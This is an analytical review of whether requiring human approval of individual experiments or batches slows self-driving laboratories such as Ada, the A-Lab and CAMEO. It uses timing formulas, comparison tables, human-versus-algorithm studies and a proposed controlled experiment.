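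Those two cases are weak evidence about chemists in general. In one, a simulated problem with a single variable, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten. The other compares people with random search, not with a learning algorithm. A larger test in the review compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 expert chemists on stored reaction data with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the optimiser had overtaken them on average. A factor of 6 over random search therefore doesn't mean that a laboratory works six times as fast as a chemist.

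The acceleration factor also depends on the target. In one study of tough 3D structures, the same kind of search has an acceleration factor of 18 if the target is the best result from a grid of 600 designs, and 56 if it is the best result the optimiser found within a time budget. Some problems are also harder than others, so Volk and Abolhasani warn against judging laboratories by how quickly they optimise different things. Of the 17 studies they surveyed, 11 did not compare the algorithm with any alternative.

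Only seven of the 33 factors come from physical experiments with both methods. The rest come from stored data or computer models, where nobody has to approve anything or restock supplies. The highest factor, Ada's 100, comes from a computer model. MacLeod and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all four palladium campaigns, then used it to compare the algorithm with random search. Without simulated measurement noise, the algorithm needed fewer than 100 simulated experiments to do better than 10,000 random ones. Its advantage shrank when the team added noise, though it still beat random search.

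The team calculated the acceleration factor as n_b/n_a, where n_a is the number of experiments the algorithm has run and n_b is the number random search needs to do at least as well. The formula does not include time. If the algorithm runs 100 experiments and random search needs 10,000, the factor is 100. At Ada's rate of two experiments an hour, the searches take 50 and 5,000 hours, so the ratio of times is also 100. But if a person took 24 hours to approve each guided experiment, the guided search would take 2,450 hours. Random search would still take 5,000 hours if someone approved its whole list at the start. The guided search would then be only about twice as fast, even though its acceleration factor would still be 100.

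People can change an acceleration factor by changing which experiments run. If a reviewer refuses some of the algorithm's proposals, the algorithm learns from different data and may need more experiments to reach the target, or fewer if the refusals are good.

### The cost of waiting for approval

A simple formula gives the duration of a campaign in which each batch has to wait for approval:

T = (N/b)(t + a)

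N is the total number of experiments, b the number in each batch, t the time to run one batch, and a the wait for approval before each batch. The number of batches is N/b, rounded up if necessary. The formula assumes that the laboratory runs one batch at a time and does nothing else while it waits. Approval lengthens the campaign by a fraction a/t, regardless of the number of batches. A ten-minute wait adds a third to a 30-minute experiment but only about 1% to one that takes 14 hours.

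Ada and the A-Lab are useful hypothetical cases because their teams published how fast each system ran. Neither team reports approvals of the kind described here.

Ada usually takes 30 minutes per film, so 50 experiments without approval take 25 hours. If someone spends ten minutes approving each one, the total is 50 × 40 minutes, or about 33 hours, provided a reviewer is available around the clock. If reviewers are present only eight hours a day, Ada can complete 12 experiments a day and finishes all 50 on the fifth morning.

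The campaign then takes a little over 97 hours, compared with 25 without approval. Reviewing accounts for about eight of the extra 72 hours, and the other 64 are the four nights when nobody was there. A reviewer who worked twice as fast would save about four hours, while approving experiments overnight would save up to 64. If the campaign started on a Thursday, a weekend would add another two days.

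In the formula, *a* therefore has to include the wait before anyone looks at the request as well as the time they spend on it. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, modelled this wait for a project that ran on computers instead of robots, where researchers had to restart calculations or fix errors at unpredictable times. They assumed an average wait of one hour during the working day, three in the evening, five at night and 24 at weekends. The average over a whole week is about nine hours, and weekends account for three-quarters of it.

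These waits are assumptions about a researcher's habits, and the researcher in the model was restarting calculations, not judging proposals, but comparing the waits with hands-on work is still useful. Kavalsky and colleagues timed a researcher doing six routine tasks, which took 49 minutes in total. Software did several of them around 1,000 times faster, but even doing all six instantly would have saved far less time than removing one average wait. The team distinguishes "project time" from "researcher time", and approvals need the same distinction because one that takes ten minutes of researcher time can add a whole night to project time.

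The researcher in their model checks about six times on a weekday. If Ada's reviewer did the same and released one experiment at each check, 50 experiments would take more than eight weekdays.

Software also takes time to decide. In the replays by Liu and colleagues, a random order would have needed 14.5 injections on average to reach the best reaction, and the language-model agent needed about seven, an acceleration factor of about 2. Each injection counted as 15 minutes, and in campaigns of 8 to 24 injections the agent spent a total of 10 to 24 minutes reasoning. Even if all 24 minutes came before the seventh injection, the agent would have reached the best reaction about 1.7 times as fast as the random order. The reasoning time had little effect because the instrument was slow. An instrument that took one minute per sample would have been idle for much of the campaign while the agent reasoned.

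Approving each furnace load would have delayed the A-Lab much less than approving each experiment would have delayed Ada. Szymanski and colleagues heated samples in loads of up to eight, so 353 samples needed at least 45 loads. At ten minutes per approval, 45 loads would have taken 7.5 hours over 17 days, or about 26 minutes a day. Even if the whole laboratory had stopped during every approval, the campaign would have been less than 2% longer.

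There were at least 45 loads, and there would have been more if some were partly empty. If the loads averaged five samples, the maximum number of initial recipes for one target, there would have been 71 loads, and approving them would have taken about 42 minutes a day. Having no reviewer at night matters less here than at Ada, because a reviewer could approve a load for each of the four furnaces before going home, and each load needed about seven hours of heating before it began to cool. Most of the successful recipes were also available before the run began, so someone could have approved them in advance.

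### Approving one batch while another runs

The cost of approval nearly disappears if someone reviews the next batch while the machines are still working on the current one. As long as the review takes no longer than the batch, the duration is

T = a + (N/b)t

because only the first approval holds anything up. Fifty experiments on Ada would take 25 hours and 10 minutes instead of 33 hours. The reviewer spends as long on the work as before, but the robot doesn't wait.

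Reviewing Ada's next proposal during an experiment saves time, but the software must then choose that proposal before the current result is available. It may pick something it would have rejected half an hour later. Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023), in *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, measured the effect of such delays in simulation, using a model built from 177 of Ada's spray-coating experiments. They withheld each result until another one, three, five or seven experiments had finished, and compared these searches with one that got every result immediately. Each search ran to 100 experiments, and the team averaged 30 trials per setting.

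They scored the searches by cumulative regret, which adds up the gap between the best result so far and the best possible result after each experiment. If the best possible score is 10 and a search has reached 4, 7, 9 and 10 after its first four experiments, its regret is 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 10. A search that also starts at 4 but makes each later gain one experiment later has reached 4, 4, 7 and 9, for a regret of 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 16. In the simulations, regret rose with the delay for every strategy that learned from results. All of those strategies did better than random search, even with a delay of seven.

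Wen and colleagues did not convert regret into hours, so their results do not show whether overlapping experiments saves time overall. It may well do so, because in their illustration a four-station laboratory completes nine experiments in the time it would take to run three in sequence, and the extra experiments could easily make up for less informed choices. They suggest running experiments one at a time when each is expensive, and overlapping them when they are cheap or the aim is to explore.

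Waiting for approval also doesn't slow learning if the laboratory has other work it can choose without the missing result. The A-Lab had 57 targets and four furnaces. While a person considered a new recipe for one phosphate, the robots could have heated samples for an unrelated oxide. A ten-minute approval would have delayed the phosphate samples without necessarily delaying the campaign.

To apply the right formula, a reader therefore needs to know what the machines did during the wait. The statement "a scientist reviewed each batch" doesn't include this information, but time stamps or a description of which steps ran in parallel can provide it.

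### Larger batches mean fewer chances to learn

The easiest way to reduce the number of approvals is to make each one cover more experiments. If Ada's 50 experiments were approved in batches of ten, a reviewer would make five decisions instead of 50. But the algorithm would have to choose all ten films in a batch before it had results from any of them.

A group at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois measured this trade-off with real robots. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) describes seven runs in which robots mixed four dyes to match a shade of grey. Every run produced 128 samples, but the batch size doubled from run to run, from one to 64. The first batch was random, and an algorithm used the results to choose later batches. The experiment also appears in *Towards a Modular Architecture for Science Factories* (2023),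 which describes the system the robots ran on.

Runs with smaller batches generally matched the colour more closely but took longer. With a batch size of one, the algorithm could learn from new results 127 times, and the run took 8 hours and 12 minutes without human intervention. With a batch size of 64, there were only two batches and the first was random, so the algorithm could learn only once. The team did only one run at each size, and chance affected the results because the starting colours were random and the algorithm kept adding random mixtures. The runs therefore show the direction of the effect but not how much each increase in batch size reduces accuracy.

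Nobody approved batches in that experiment, but if someone had spent ten minutes approving each one, this would have added more than 21 hours to the run with single samples and 20 minutes to the run with batches of 64. With batches of eight, approvals would have added 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the algorithm could still have learned 15 times. Larger batches saved time even without approvals, because the robot arm had to carry the plate to the camera and back for every batch. In the run with single samples, moving the plate took about three of the eight hours.

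Computer tests suggest that choosing experiments in moderate batches often does little harm to the results. In *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024), the results from a fixed number of evaluations got only slightly worse as the batch size rose from one to 32, then worsened gradually up to 128. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that choosing one candidate at a time needed the fewest evaluations, but that larger batches achieved competitive final results in much less computing time. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* compares simulated batches of 24, 48 and 96. Five batches of 24 were generally enough to get close to the best conditions on most of the data sets, so a person approving each batch would have made five decisions for 120 reactions.

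Such results depend on how the software fills a batch. If it takes the candidates with the highest scores, it may choose a cluster of near-identical experiments, as *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains. Better methods choose more varied experiments. A reviewer could also catch this problem, since near-duplicates are easy to spot in a list and can be questioned without a model of the chemistry.

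Batch size also affects the running time t, so a reader who changes b in the formula must change t too. In *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization*, a team planned up to 192 reactions of about two hours each. Running them one at a time would have taken 16 days. The team instead planned 24 loops of eight reactions, which they expected to take four days. The batches were eight times as large but the campaign was only four times as fast, because the robot started the reactions 15 minutes apart and each loop took about four hours.

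If a person needed ten minutes to approve each decision and was available around the clock, approvals would add 32 hours to the one-at-a-time plan and four hours to the plan with loops of eight. But with loops of eight, the software would have 23 chances to learn from new results before choosing again, instead of 191.

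## Did finer approval go with slower campaigns?

In principle, approving every experiment takes longer than approving a whole campaign once. If approval were the main influence on speed, the campaigns in which scientists approved every experiment should have run the fewest experiments a day.

In the table, S marks an entry the researchers state, and I marks one a reader has to infer or calculate. The second column gives the smallest amount of work that people routinely signed off after the run began. It excludes one-off decisions, such as the researcher's decision to requeue two failed samples in Liu and colleagues' campaign. Coscientist and ChemCrow are absent because neither ran a physical campaign of several rounds.

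| Campaign | Finest routine sign-off | Experiments per day | Longest unattended run | Confirmed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye mixing | Whole campaign (S) | 288 mixtures, at its four-hour pace (I) | About 4 hours (S) | Target matched in five of six campaigns (I) |
| Mobile chemist | Whole campaign (I) | 86 mixtures (I) | Unknown | One mixture, remade by hand (S) |
| Ada, palladium films | Whole campaign (I) | 48 films while running (I) | Unknown; supplies lasted 20–30 hours (S) | Three recipes, sprayed onto glass (S) |
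| Liu and colleagues' agent | Whole campaign (S) | 37 samples, at the pace of its longest stretch (I) | 8 hours 27 minutes without a message (S) | One product, checked against a reference sample (S) |
| Ada, solar-cell material | Whole campaign (I) | At least 28 films (I) | About 2 hours 20 minutes (I) | One recipe, remade ten times (S) |
| A-Lab | List of 57 targets (S) | 21 recipes (I) | Unknown | 36 targets, disputed (S) |
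| SAMPLE | Whole campaign (I) | 1.3 enzymes (I) | Unknown | Four enzymes, retested (S) |
| Adam | Whole campaign (I) | Capacity of 1,000 wells (S), or about ten gene tests (I) | Unknown; capacity of a few days (S) | Two of 12 new hypotheses, by enzyme assay (I) |
| Eve | One stage of screening (I) | Capacity of 10,000 compounds (S) | Unknown | One drug, retested on purified enzymes (S) |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | One round (S) | 155 mixtures (I) | Unknown | One recipe, remade by hand (S) |
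| CRESt | One command, covering an unknown number of recipes (S) | About 10 chemistries (I) | Unknown | One catalyst, used in a fuel cell (S) |
| Dye-like molecules | One round of reagent purchases (I) | Unknown | Unknown | 294 molecules (S) |
| Robin | One round (S) | Unknown | None, as people did the bench work (S) | One drug, effective in two analyses (S) |
| Organic lasers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 21 materials (S) |
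| CAMEO | One sample (I) | 46 blends, at its ten-hour pace (I) | At most one sample (I) | The best of 177 blends (S) |

Daily rates did not fall as approval became finer. Seven of the campaigns that people approved only as a whole have daily rates from actual runs, ranging more than 200-fold, from 1.3 enzymes to 288 dye mixtures. CAMEO, where an expert worked on every sample, falls in the middle of that range. It processed samples about twice as fast as the A-Lab, where people approved one list at the start. The protein-synthesis team changed ingredients and equipment between rounds, yet only the dye-mixing robot tested more mixtures a day than they did.

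CAMEO is also the only campaign in the finest group, and its expert analysed data rather than giving permission. So the table contains no clear case of people routinely approving individual experiments, the practice most likely to slow a laboratory down.

Unattended run time does seem to be related to approval, but only because any approval ends an unattended run by definition. Few teams report unattended run time, and other figures are easily mistaken for it. For example, *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis* gives 21.6 hours of continuous operation for the mobile chemist, but this is how long the robot's battery lasts on a full charge, not how long people stayed away.

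### Why the table cannot show cause

Most of the variation in the rates probably comes from how long each experiment takes. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot that searched for better ways to turn stem cells into retinal cells. It tested 143 conditions in 111 days, or 1.3 a day, compared with 86 a day for the mobile chemist. Both systems used Bayesian optimisation to choose batches of experiments, but the cells had to grow and change type, while the mobile chemist's samples needed only a few hours under a lamp and in an instrument.

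Laboratories also differ in how many samples they process at once. The A-Lab could heat 32 samples together in four furnaces, while the first version of Ada handled one film at a time. MacLeod and colleagues expected Ada's throughput to fall as they added steps, and planned separate modules that could run in parallel to compensate. Working hours also affect throughput. Brown and colleagues cite a production line for thin-film solar cells with an estimated throughput of 216 devices per workday. If a workday is eight hours, the same line running around the clock would make 648 without any change in approval.

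The units also differ. Adam's capacity is a count of wells, and a laboratory that counts wells will look faster than one that counts finished tests, even if both do the same work.

Equipment faults and supply shortages stop machines whether or not anyone approves experiments. In the A-Lab, Szymanski and colleagues found that the exception rate generally fell as the laboratory processed more samples, because the team learned how the equipment failed and wrote automatic responses. If a team ran its closely supervised campaigns first and its unsupervised ones later, the later campaigns would therefore be faster even if approval caused no delay.

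How often scientists sign off may depend on how fast the experiments run. People have more reason to check each experiment when it is slow and expensive, and Hung and colleagues recommend frequent decisions in that case. Laboratories that follow this advice would show finer approval alongside lower throughput, but the slow experiments would have led to the finer approval rather than resulted from it.

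Finally, the table includes only published campaigns. It leaves out any team that gave up after months of waiting for signatures, and any robot that ran a broken assay unattended for a month. Nobody knows which kind of failure is more common. Even among the 111 published studies that Adesiji and colleagues found by searching for "self-driving lab", only 40% reported any direct effort to benchmark performance.

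### Chemists choosing from an algorithm's list

Better evidence comes from studies that keep the task the same and change what people do. *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019) compared chemists, an algorithm and teams of both on a crystallisation problem at the University of Glasgow. The compound was a wheel-shaped cluster containing 120 molybdenum atoms and six cerium atoms. An automated platform mixed the ingredients in different amounts, and the researchers left the mixtures overnight before checking for crystals under a bright lamp. They wanted to learn which mixtures crystallise, so they judged each method by how well a model trained on its data predicted the outcomes of 989 experiments.

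In the joint teams, the algorithm proposed 20 experiments per round. A chemist picked ten to carry out, and the team discarded the rest. After ten rounds, each run had added 100 experiments to a shared starting set.

| Method | Runs | Prediction accuracy after 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | – | 66.5% |
| Chemists alone | 2 | 66.3 ± 1.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 2 | 71.8 ± 0.3% |
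| Chemist and algorithm | 3 | 75.6 ± 1.8% |

The joint teams beat the algorithm by 3.8 percentage points, or about 38 more correct predictions out of 989. The chemists working alone ended up no better than the starting data, which is surprising because they knew this kind of chemistry. One explored almost as widely as the algorithm, while the other barely beat random search. With only two runs, the average is weak evidence about chemists in general.

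For the first 50 experiments, the joint teams and the algorithm covered similar amounts of the region where crystals form. The teams then pulled ahead, and by the end they had covered about a third more than the algorithm. The chemists' judgement therefore seems to have helped most in the second half of the search.

This is the closest published test of approval between batches, because the chemists could refuse the software's proposals but could not add their own. It was still an odd form of approval, since they had to refuse exactly half of every list, even if all 20 proposals looked sensible. The study also didn't compare the chemists with a program that discarded ten of the algorithm's 20 proposals at random, so some of the gain could have come from drawing on a longer list rather than from the chemists' judgement.

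The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the group's 2017 study of the same cluster, the algorithm reached 82.4%, chemists 77.1% and random search 68.1%. The algorithm's scores in the two studies differ by much more than the joint teams' lead, so the studies' percentages are not directly comparable. The participants were also insiders, since the author contributions identify two co-authors as "the humans who talked".

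Duros and colleagues do not report how long the chemists took to choose. That time would probably have had little effect on the campaign's speed, since the platform ran ten experiments a day and the crystals needed a night to form. The study shows that people can make a fixed number of experiments more informative, but not that their choices save time.

### Engineers handing over to an algorithm

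Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, varied how long people stayed in charge. The team, from the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, simulated a common task, etching a deep, narrow hole into a layer of silicon dioxide. Players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and the simulator returned an image of the hole and six measurements, all of which had to meet the target.

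The score was money. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000 for operating the machine. A player who tests N recipes in batches of b therefore spends

C = $1,000 × (N + N/b).

Engineers usually submitted four recipes at a time, at $1,250 per recipe. After their initial data, the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 per recipe. The batch charge works much like a wait for approval, since smaller batches mean more charges or more waits but give the player more chances to learn.

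Six engineers played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The team then ran three types of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The team let one unsuccessful run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

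The team then gave the algorithms the best engineer's data up to one of five points, labelled A to E, along with narrower ranges for the settings. After the handover, the engineer had no further say. At point A, the three algorithms beat the engineer's cost of $105,000 in 20%, 43% and 42% of attempts, respectively. Costs fell as the algorithms received more of the engineer's data, up to point C, where the best algorithm reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000. After point C, costs rose again because the engineer was paying for experiments that an algorithm would have chosen better.

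Much of the engineer's contribution may have come from narrowing the ranges. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target in the full space and a 0.27% chance, 90 times as high, within the engineer's ranges. The team estimated that choosing recipes at random within those ranges would beat the engineer's cost 13% of the time. The best algorithm beat it only 11% of the time when searching the full space without help. People can sign off on ranges once, before a campaign starts, without delaying the experiments.

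The main limitation is that the study used a simulator rather than a real laboratory. A conference talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the simulated environment as "not precisely predictive". The simulator did not include drifting equipment, late deliveries or unavailable reviewers. The headline saving also compares the median of 100 attempts with one run by one engineer, although the team saw the same rise and fall with other engineers. The algorithms, unlike the engineers, could not use the images of the hole. The best moment to hand over was clear only afterwards, so a laboratory starting a new process would have to guess when to do it.

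Both studies test human choice, which gives people more control than approval does. An engineer who designs a recipe can take the search in a new direction, while a reviewer who can only say yes or no has to wait for the software to propose it. The results therefore probably overstate how much a reviewer could help, and they may also understate how much a reviewer could hurt. Kanarik and colleagues' algorithms changed many settings at once without giving reasons, whereas 95% of the engineers' recipes changed only one or two. The team warns that engineers will have to resist intervening in searches they don't understand, because intervening could raise costs.

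### Other comparisons

The test in Adesiji and colleagues' review fits the handover result. In it, 50 expert chemists were ahead of an optimiser only at the start. Within 50 experiments, the optimiser found the best conditions in the data set, which none of the chemists found. Each chemist worked alone on stored results, so this test did not involve approval or waiting either.

It is not obvious why people helped early in these two comparisons but late in the Glasgow one. The Glasgow teams were mapping a boundary, while the others were looking for an optimum. Experts may know roughly where good conditions lie, which is most useful at the start of an optimisation. In Glasgow, everyone began with a set of successful and failed experiments, so the algorithm already had that kind of information.

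Studies from 2025 and 2026 came close to testing the effect of approval, but none did. *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (2026) describes an earlier tool from the same team that let people vote during a run on where clean experiments ended and noisy ones began. People could vote only in the early stages, when the team assumed novel results were most likely. The team now considers this a limitation and wants a better balance. Qin and colleagues kept the dye-mixing task and robot the same but changed the algorithm, not the human role. The protein-synthesis team used a language-model reviewer in only some rounds, but too much else changed between rounds for a fair comparison.

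### Does waiting for people waste machine time?

The argument that finer approval slows campaigns relies mostly on arithmetic, such as the nights Ada would lose if its reviewers worked only in the daytime. None of the teams in the table published a log of approval requests and replies, so nobody has measured the loss in a real campaign. The best direct evidence that a person can limit a campaign's speed comes from CAMEO, where the expert's analysis could take much longer than the X-ray measurement. Software that did the same analysis would have removed that delay without affecting anyone's right to refuse a sample.

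In other campaigns, removing a human approval would have saved little time, because deliveries and breakdowns were already holding up SAMPLE, and a slow instrument was holding up the mobile chemist.

Waiting for approval therefore noticeably slows quick experiments that run one at a time, especially at night, but has little effect on most of the slow or parallel laboratories in the table.

### Does human judgement save experiments or prevent false results?

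Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues (2024), in *The future of self-driving laboratories*, argue for keeping people inside the loop. They write that faster data collection alone has not been enough to speed up the discovery of materials, and that workflows should also draw on human intuition and experience. Their paper is a perspective article, not an experiment, but it gets some support from the Glasgow study, where people made the experiments more informative, and the Lam Research study, where they halved the cost.

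How much judgement a review has to contribute depends on the length of the experiment. Suppose a reviewer spends time a on each proposal while the machine stands idle, and correctly refuses a share r of the proposals because they would have taught nothing. Each experiment takes time t. Reviewing N proposals and running the rest takes Na + N(1 − r)t, compared with Nt for running them all. The review saves time only if

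r > a/t.

A ten-minute review of each proposal saves time on 30-minute experiments only if the reviewer correctly rejects more than a third of the proposals as useless. For 14-hour experiments, just over 1% is enough. An expert could plausibly catch that many, but nothing in the published campaigns suggests that people can reliably catch a third. The Glasgow chemists rejected half of the proposals, but nobody ran the rejected experiments, so it is impossible to tell how many would have been useful.

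People can also write some of this judgement into the software. For one A-Lab target, CaTiNiP2O9, the available ingredients and temperatures allowed 72 experiments. The software removed 24 of them immediately because earlier runs had shown that one calcium ingredient turns into another when heated. It then found that every remaining combination followed one of two routes, so it could skip many more. Szymanski and colleagues report that this kind of reasoning can shrink a search by up to 80%. A chemist approving each recipe might have rejected the same experiments, but the robots would have had to wait for each decision.

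The evidence on false results is stronger, but it concerns sign-off on the interpretation of results rather than on experiments. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error", and several campaigns accepted interpretations that people later rejected or doubted. These include A-Lab's interpretations for four compounds, which Szymanski and colleagues later found inconclusive, and Adam's hypothesis about the gene BCY1. Approving the experiments in advance would not have prevented either problem, because the experiments were reasonable and the mistakes were in interpreting the results.

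SAMPLE's software recovered from its false results, but a false success at the A-Lab ended work on that target. Checking results is most valuable where the software stops or changes direction because of a single reading.

The evidence is good for having people set the limits of a search and check its results, but much weaker for having them approve each experiment in between.

### The missing experiment

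A direct test would run the same task on the same platform with three levels of approval. In one set of campaigns, people would approve only the goal and limits. In another, they would accept or refuse the experiments in each batch before it ran. In the third, they would decide on each experiment just before it started.

The software should pick experiments eight at a time in every campaign, whoever approves them. If it picked one at a time under single approval and eight at a time under batch approval, it would learn at different rates, and the effect of approval would be mixed up with the effect of batch size. With 48 experiments per campaign, as in the dye-mixing study, people would make 48 decisions under single approval and review six lists under batch approval. If a reviewer refuses an experiment, the software's next choice should replace it, so that reviewers can't introduce their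 own.

Two further sets of campaigns would separate waiting from judgement.

| Type of campaign | What happens before an experiment runs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign approval | Nothing after the start | The baseline |
| Batch approval | A person accepts or refuses items on a list of eight | The overall effect of batch approval |
| Single approval | A person accepts or refuses each experiment | The overall effect of single approval |
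| Delay only | A program waits as long as people did, then accepts | The cost of waiting |
| Random refusal | A program refuses as often as people did, at random and without delay | Whether human refusals are better than chance |

A short pilot would provide realistic waits and refusal rates for the two automated versions. Reviewers should keep their normal working hours, since a study with someone on call all night would miss most of the delay. Each reviewer should do both types of human approval, because the Glasgow chemists and the Lam engineers varied so much.

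The log should record when each request appeared, when someone opened it, when they decided and whether the machine was idle in the meantime. Refills and faults need separate entries. Reviewers should give a reason for every refusal, but the team would have to check those reasons against the reviewers' choices. One Glasgow chemist said the amount of acid was an important guide, yet the selected experiments were spread evenly across the range of acid amounts.

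After each campaign, the robot should run a random sample of the refused experiments, because this is the only way to find out whether the refusals were right. People who don't know which type of approval a campaign had should then check its results. The main outcome would be the time to a confirmed result, reported with the number of experiments and the number of false results.

The platform should run the types of campaign in random order, so that gradual improvements to the equipment don't favour whichever comes last. If the time to reach the target typically varies by half its average, the platform would need about 16 campaigns of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between two types, and about 63 of each to detect a reduction of a quarter. Running 16 four-hour campaigns of each of the five types would take 320 hours of machine time, or about 13 days, excluding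 any waits.

Dye mixing would be feasible, but it would be a poor test of judgement, because an expert knows little about mixing food colouring that the software can't learn in a few tries. The Glasgow crystals would suit expert reviewers better, but each campaign takes about ten days, so 80 would occupy one platform for more than two years. A team could instead have chemists accept or refuse proposals on stored reaction data, where the results of refused experiments are already known, and use a fast robot to measure the waits for approval.
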